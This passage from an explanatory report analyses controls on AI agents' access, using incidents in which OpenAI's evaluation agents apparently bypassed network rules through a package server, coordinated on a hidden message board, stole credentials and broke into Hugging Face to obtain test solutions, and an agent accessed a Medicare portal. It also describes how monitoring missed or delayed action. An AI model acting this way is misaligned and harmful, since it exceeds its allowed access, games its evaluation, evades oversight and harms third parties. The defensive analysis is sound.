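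The number of false alarms depends on how exact the rules and records are. In Conflux's constructed cases, using the record of actual contributors led to no refusals of secure tasks, while using the record of possible authors led to refusals of 35 out of 208. If the same share applied to a company with 10,000 sessions a day and five escalations, the record of possible authors would cause about 1,680 false alerts a day. The record of actual contributors would cause none, though 208 constructed cases can't show that the rate would stay at zero in practice.

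A refusal doesn't show why the agent attempted the blocked action. Fixed rules also can't catch misuse that they permit, such as a thief who only reads invoices. A company still needs other monitoring for both problems.

After refusing a call, Progent usually sends a message suggesting that the agent try other tools or arguments. This helps an honest agent finish its task, but it may also lead an agent to look for another way in. Progent can instead stop the agent or ask the user. In the invented log, the agent turned to the manager's token two seconds after it was first refused. The company could pause the session immediately when the agent attempts something its job never requires, such as releasing a payment, but let the agent continue when a missing label might explain the refusal.

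## What incidents show about the speed of damage and of detection

An alert limits damage only if somebody acts on it. In the two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's monitoring raised two alerts about agents in its test environment. Staff investigated both, but they let the evaluation continue after the 27 June alert, and evaluations resumed two days after the 5 July alert. OpenAI and Hugging Face have each published an account of the incident, so the incident provides a real value for the detection delay, A, which the earlier calculations assumed.

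The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran the test in an isolated environment and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, according to its technical report. An unreleased research model did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might store the test's solutions. Hugging Face believes the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat, according to its summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). No outsider had planted instructions, but messages from other agents led many of the agents to join.

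### Ten weeks of signals

The times below are in UTC and mostly come from the event log in OpenAI's report. The time of the last action at Hugging Face comes from Hugging Face's own timeline, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on an internal software package server |
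| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 26 June, 20:15 | Agents gain administrator rights on the package server |
| 27 June | Monitoring raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage and another alert, OpenAI takes the server offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
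| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action at Hugging Face, after its security team cuts network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion and says it has revoked the affected credentials |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Monitoring at OpenAI raises an alert about agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems |
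| 20 July | OpenAI recognises that its agents were probably behind the intrusion |

People at OpenAI had therefore seen agents breaking the rules more than six weeks before any data left Hugging Face. The report records no response to the May observation. On 27 June, the responders traced the suspicious traffic to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board. Their diagnosis was right, but the evaluation kept running. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but security alerts may have looked routine during a test of hacking skills.

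A simple rule that reports every new account, like the third check in the invented log, might have given them a stronger signal. The agents created two new administrator accounts within 22 minutes of gaining administrator rights, and the rule would have raised an alert at 20:28 on 26 June. Responders found an unauthorised account on 5 July, nearly nine days later, and only because the server had stopped working.

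The revocation of 5 July also had only a temporary effect. OpenAI rebuilt the server without the shared credential, but agents found another flaw and were back on the internet about 47 hours after the rebuilt server went online. The research model had also trained during the weeks when the old message board existed, and its agents set up a new board by different means. Revoking a credential does not change what a model has learned in training. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem when it resumed its work. The leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

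OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Nobody outside the company has published a review of how it handled those signals. METR's independent review (2026) focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation.

### A slow attack by machine standards

Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of 163 an hour. The invoice agent makes 17,600 calls in 59 minutes. According to noze, the agents took most of these actions on a single day, but even all 17,600 in one day would average only 12 a minute.

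The harm was still large. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one machine to administrator access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in under 13 hours. The bound on damage is measured in calls, which is a poor guide to harm here. At 5 calls a second, an agent could have made more than a million calls between the first theft of data and the last recorded action.

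Short sessions didn't stop the agents either. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a swarm of short-lived isolated environments, so each agent already ran only briefly. But the agents left credentials and techniques for each other on a message board that outlasted those environments. On 11 July, Hugging Face credentials appeared there 26 minutes after the first data left the company. A five-minute token would have expired by then, but the agent that found it could have used it immediately, and other agents later repeated the theft.

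Some credentials at OpenAI lasted far too long. On 9 July the rebuilt package server issued access tokens valid for a year to callers who hadn't logged in. On 13 July agents stole the key the server used to sign its tokens, and on 19 July agents running on a different model used material left from that theft to create a new administrator token. Limiting token lifetimes doesn't stop someone who can sign new tokens. OpenAI would have had to discover the theft and then replace the signing key.

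OpenAI's analysis gives some support to limiting the length of each run. The longer a model could work on a task, the more likely it was to take part in the message board. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. An agent that had to stop after a fixed amount of work might have given up on a task it couldn't solve before it began looking for other ways to get the answer. But the hardest tasks also take the longest, so the pattern doesn't show how much a limit alone would have helped.

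### How each company noticed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a language model that sorts its security alerts. The model relied on several weak signals together rather than any single alert, which fits the earlier case for combining signals. The agents obtained the first data early on a Saturday and made their last recorded move about 58 hours later, on Monday afternoon. Hugging Face hasn't said when the first useful alert appeared. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that a weekend alert may have reached staff late.

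Hugging Face then used language models to analyse the attack log in hours, when this would usually take days. It first tried commercial services, but they blocked real attack commands because their safeguards didn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model that it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company.

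OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, asking whether the intrusion had exposed OpenAI's data. It contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July because its investigators had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this is how OpenAI learned that both companies were investigating the same incident. The intrusion had ended a week earlier, so OpenAI's detection did not shorten it.

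The alert of 19 July did help OpenAI protect itself, though slowly. It concerned unusual calls made under identities associated with the package server, which is just what escalation monitoring should report. It reached OpenAI before the agents had done their worst:

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | Monitoring raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool |
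| 15:59 | Agents take full control of an underlying machine |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation |

The response took five hours and 34 minutes, enough time for the invoice agent to make about 100,000 calls. The new administrator account remained until 00:55 the next morning. Railway's engineers took three and a half hours to get from an alert to a revocation, so at both companies people took longer to react than most tokens last.

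### Whether the new monitoring would have worked

OpenAI has since expanded a system that checks its models' actions and written reasoning for signs of cheating, data theft or attempts to get around security. It claims that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is believable because the models often wrote openly about what they were trying to do. But OpenAI improved its methods after studying this incident, and the report doesn't include a false alarm rate. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach and didn't prevent it.

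The change in procedure may therefore matter more than the earlier alert. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the alert is serious, staff should now pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the pause on 19 July would have come by about 13:03, before the agents read the secrets. On 27 June the responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so the rule would have required them to stop the evaluation. Both conclusions assume that the alerts counted as serious and that staff would have followed the rule.

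An ordinary business agent is also less likely to behave as these did. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by more than a factor of 100 when they ran with the software and instructions that customers get. The Hugging Face incident shows how far an agent can go and how slowly a company may react, but not how often a company's invoice agent would try the same thing.

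### The Medicare portal

Another of OpenAI's agents had already got into a government system without anyone noticing. The agent was researching public spending on medicine and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out what happened next, based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

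| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |

The agent's access lasted about an hour, but OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find it and another four to tell the agency. It discovered the access only while reviewing past runs after the Hugging Face incident. The review covered billions of runs, so some delay in finding one portal is understandable, but the delay in telling the agency is harder to defend. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, and now says it should have shared its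 preliminary findings sooner.

The email then sat unread for almost 36 hours because it had gone to a public inbox for security tips. On 15 September, Services Australia reported the incident to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity agency, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or credentials, deleted data or kept access, so the damage was small compared with that at Hugging Face. But the agent had needed no account or password, so there was no token to expire and nothing to revoke. The portal also stayed vulnerable for 12 weeks without its owner knowing, and an attacker could have got in the same way.

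### What companies say about their own agents

Three incidents at technology companies and one at a government agency can't show how common these problems are. Surveys cover far more organisations, but they record only what managers believe or have noticed.

The largest recent survey comes from Delinea (2026), which sells software for controlling what people and agents may access. It covered 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees in eight countries, all at organisations that use AI and have at least 500 staff. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports that 42% of the leaders said their organisation had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. At those organisations, an agent keeps its access after the task until a credential expires or someone removes it. The margin of error on the 42% would be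 about two percentage points in a random sample of this size, but a bigger uncertainty is whether the people who answered resemble those who didn't.

Many companies may also find short-lived access hard to introduce. In a separate survey of more than 2,000 IT decision-makers, Delinea found in March that 59% lacked a workable alternative to permanent privileged access for agents and other automated accounts.

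The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, reports its own survey in *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026), but does not give the number of respondents or name a sponsor. A third set of figures comes from Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026). Cequence sells protection for applications and AI agents, and produced the survey of IT and security leaders with the research firm Enterprise Management Associates.

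| Survey | How many had agents exceed their limits | How fast they noticed or responded |
|---|---|---|
| Delinea | 87% in the past year | Fewer than one in five noticed the latest case as it happened; 55% took a day or longer |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 53% occasionally or sometimes; 8% never | 58% need five hours or longer to detect and respond |
| Cequence | 65%, including 29% with measurable harm | 32% can detect and contain it automatically within minutes; 55% need hours and manual work |

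These questions differ. Delinea asked about access to sensitive data, and its 87% includes suspected cases. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l'IA l'accès aux données sensibles ?* reports that about three quarters of those leaders had confirmed the case, or around 65% of all leaders. The Cloud Security Alliance counts any step beyond an agent's task, authority or access, so its figure includes both escalations and scope violations, such as a purchasing agent that emails a supplier when it should only have suggested one. The Alliance also found that 47% of organisations had suffered a security incident involving an agent in the past year.

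Delinea and Cequence sell tools that control agents at the moment they act, so both gain if readers conclude that companies need better control of this kind. That is a reason to distrust a broad count of "overreach", which can include harmless cases, but less of a reason to dismiss contradictions within the survey answers. In Cequence's survey, 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% limited agents to the access their work required.

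Missed incidents bias the figures in the opposite direction. A January survey of 228 IT and security professionals, also by the Cloud Security Alliance, found that most organisations couldn't clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that 43% used shared accounts for agents and 31% let agents act under an employee's identity. If an agent in one of these organisations opened the payroll file, the log might attribute the access to an employee, and a manager could truthfully report no known overreach.

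Undiscovered cases also make detection look faster than it is. According to Clubic, Delinea found that 19% of leaders noticed the latest overreach immediately. If these answers reflected known cases in general, and companies never discovered half of their cases, the share noticed immediately would be under 10%. OpenAI's delay over Medicare would have been one of the undiscovered cases if Hugging Face hadn't prompted the review.

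Even the reported delays strengthen the case for token expiry as a defense against theft, because a five-minute token that a thief can't renew would expire well before most of these companies responded.

### Five controls against four incidents

The table lists a verdict on each control for the Salesloft Drift token theft, the PocketOS deletion, the Hugging Face intrusion and the Medicare access, assuming that the company already had the control in place. Verdicts marked "reported" rest on what the control did in the incident, and those marked "inferred" are judgements about what it would have done.

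| Control | Drift | PocketOS | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short lifetime | Shortened, if it also limited renewal (inferred) | Prevented, if the token had expired by then (inferred) | Shortened at most (inferred) | Not affected (inferred) |
| Revocation | Shortened (reported) | Not affected (inferred) | Shortened, together with a network cut (reported) | Not affected (inferred) |
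| Operation limit | Shortened, if it counted records (inferred) | Not affected (inferred) | Shortened, if all agents shared it (inferred) | Not affected, unless it ran out first (inferred) |
| Behavioural detection | Shortened (inferred) | Not affected, unless it held the call (inferred) | Shortened at Hugging Face (reported); prevented, had OpenAI stopped the agents in June (inferred) | Prevented, if the failed attempts elsewhere had halted the agent (inferred) |
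| Fixed rules | Prevented, if they restricted where tokens worked (inferred) | Prevented (inferred) | Not affected by the rules in place (reported); prevented by a complete network block (inferred) | Prevented, if the agent could fetch only listed pages (inferred) |

Short lifetimes would have helped most with credentials that people had left where agents could find them. The PocketOS agent found its token in an unrelated file, and on 10 July OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset. If those tokens had expired, the agents would have needed another way to start, but they would still have had time to look for one, and the flaws in Hugging Face's software would still have been there.

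In each incident, revoking access depended on first detecting the misuse. The thief had used the stolen Drift tokens for at least 12 days when Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled them, and Hugging Face lost data over about 58 hours. At PocketOS, the deletion finished before anyone could have revoked the token.

An operation limit suits none of these incidents well. At PocketOS and in the Drift theft, just a few calls could do serious damage. OpenAI could have set one shared limit for all its agents, but Hugging Face couldn't have done this for agents it didn't know about. Hugging Face could have limited the calls made with each stolen credential, though the agents held many of them.

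Behavioural detection has the strongest record of use here, because Hugging Face found the agents that way and OpenAI eventually noticed the attack on its own systems the same way. As the June alert showed, detection achieves little without a rule for how to respond. Halting the Medicare agent after its failed attempts at the health institute would also have required such a rule, but that rule would have halted agents that had merely followed a broken link too.

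Fixed rules do best in the table, partly because it is easy to write a rule that would have stopped an incident once the incident has happened. A rule limiting the PocketOS token to web domains would have been natural to write in advance, because the token was meant for web domains. Few people would have thought to write a rule against a research agent attacking a statistics portal, although a short list of permitted websites would have covered it.

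OpenAI already had rules that blocked its agents from the open internet. When the rules blocked one agent's attempt to connect, the agent got out through the package server, which it was allowed to use. The proofs that fixed rules prevent escalation don't cover this kind of bypass. OpenAI has since removed the package server from these environments and put the agents behind two independent layers of network control.
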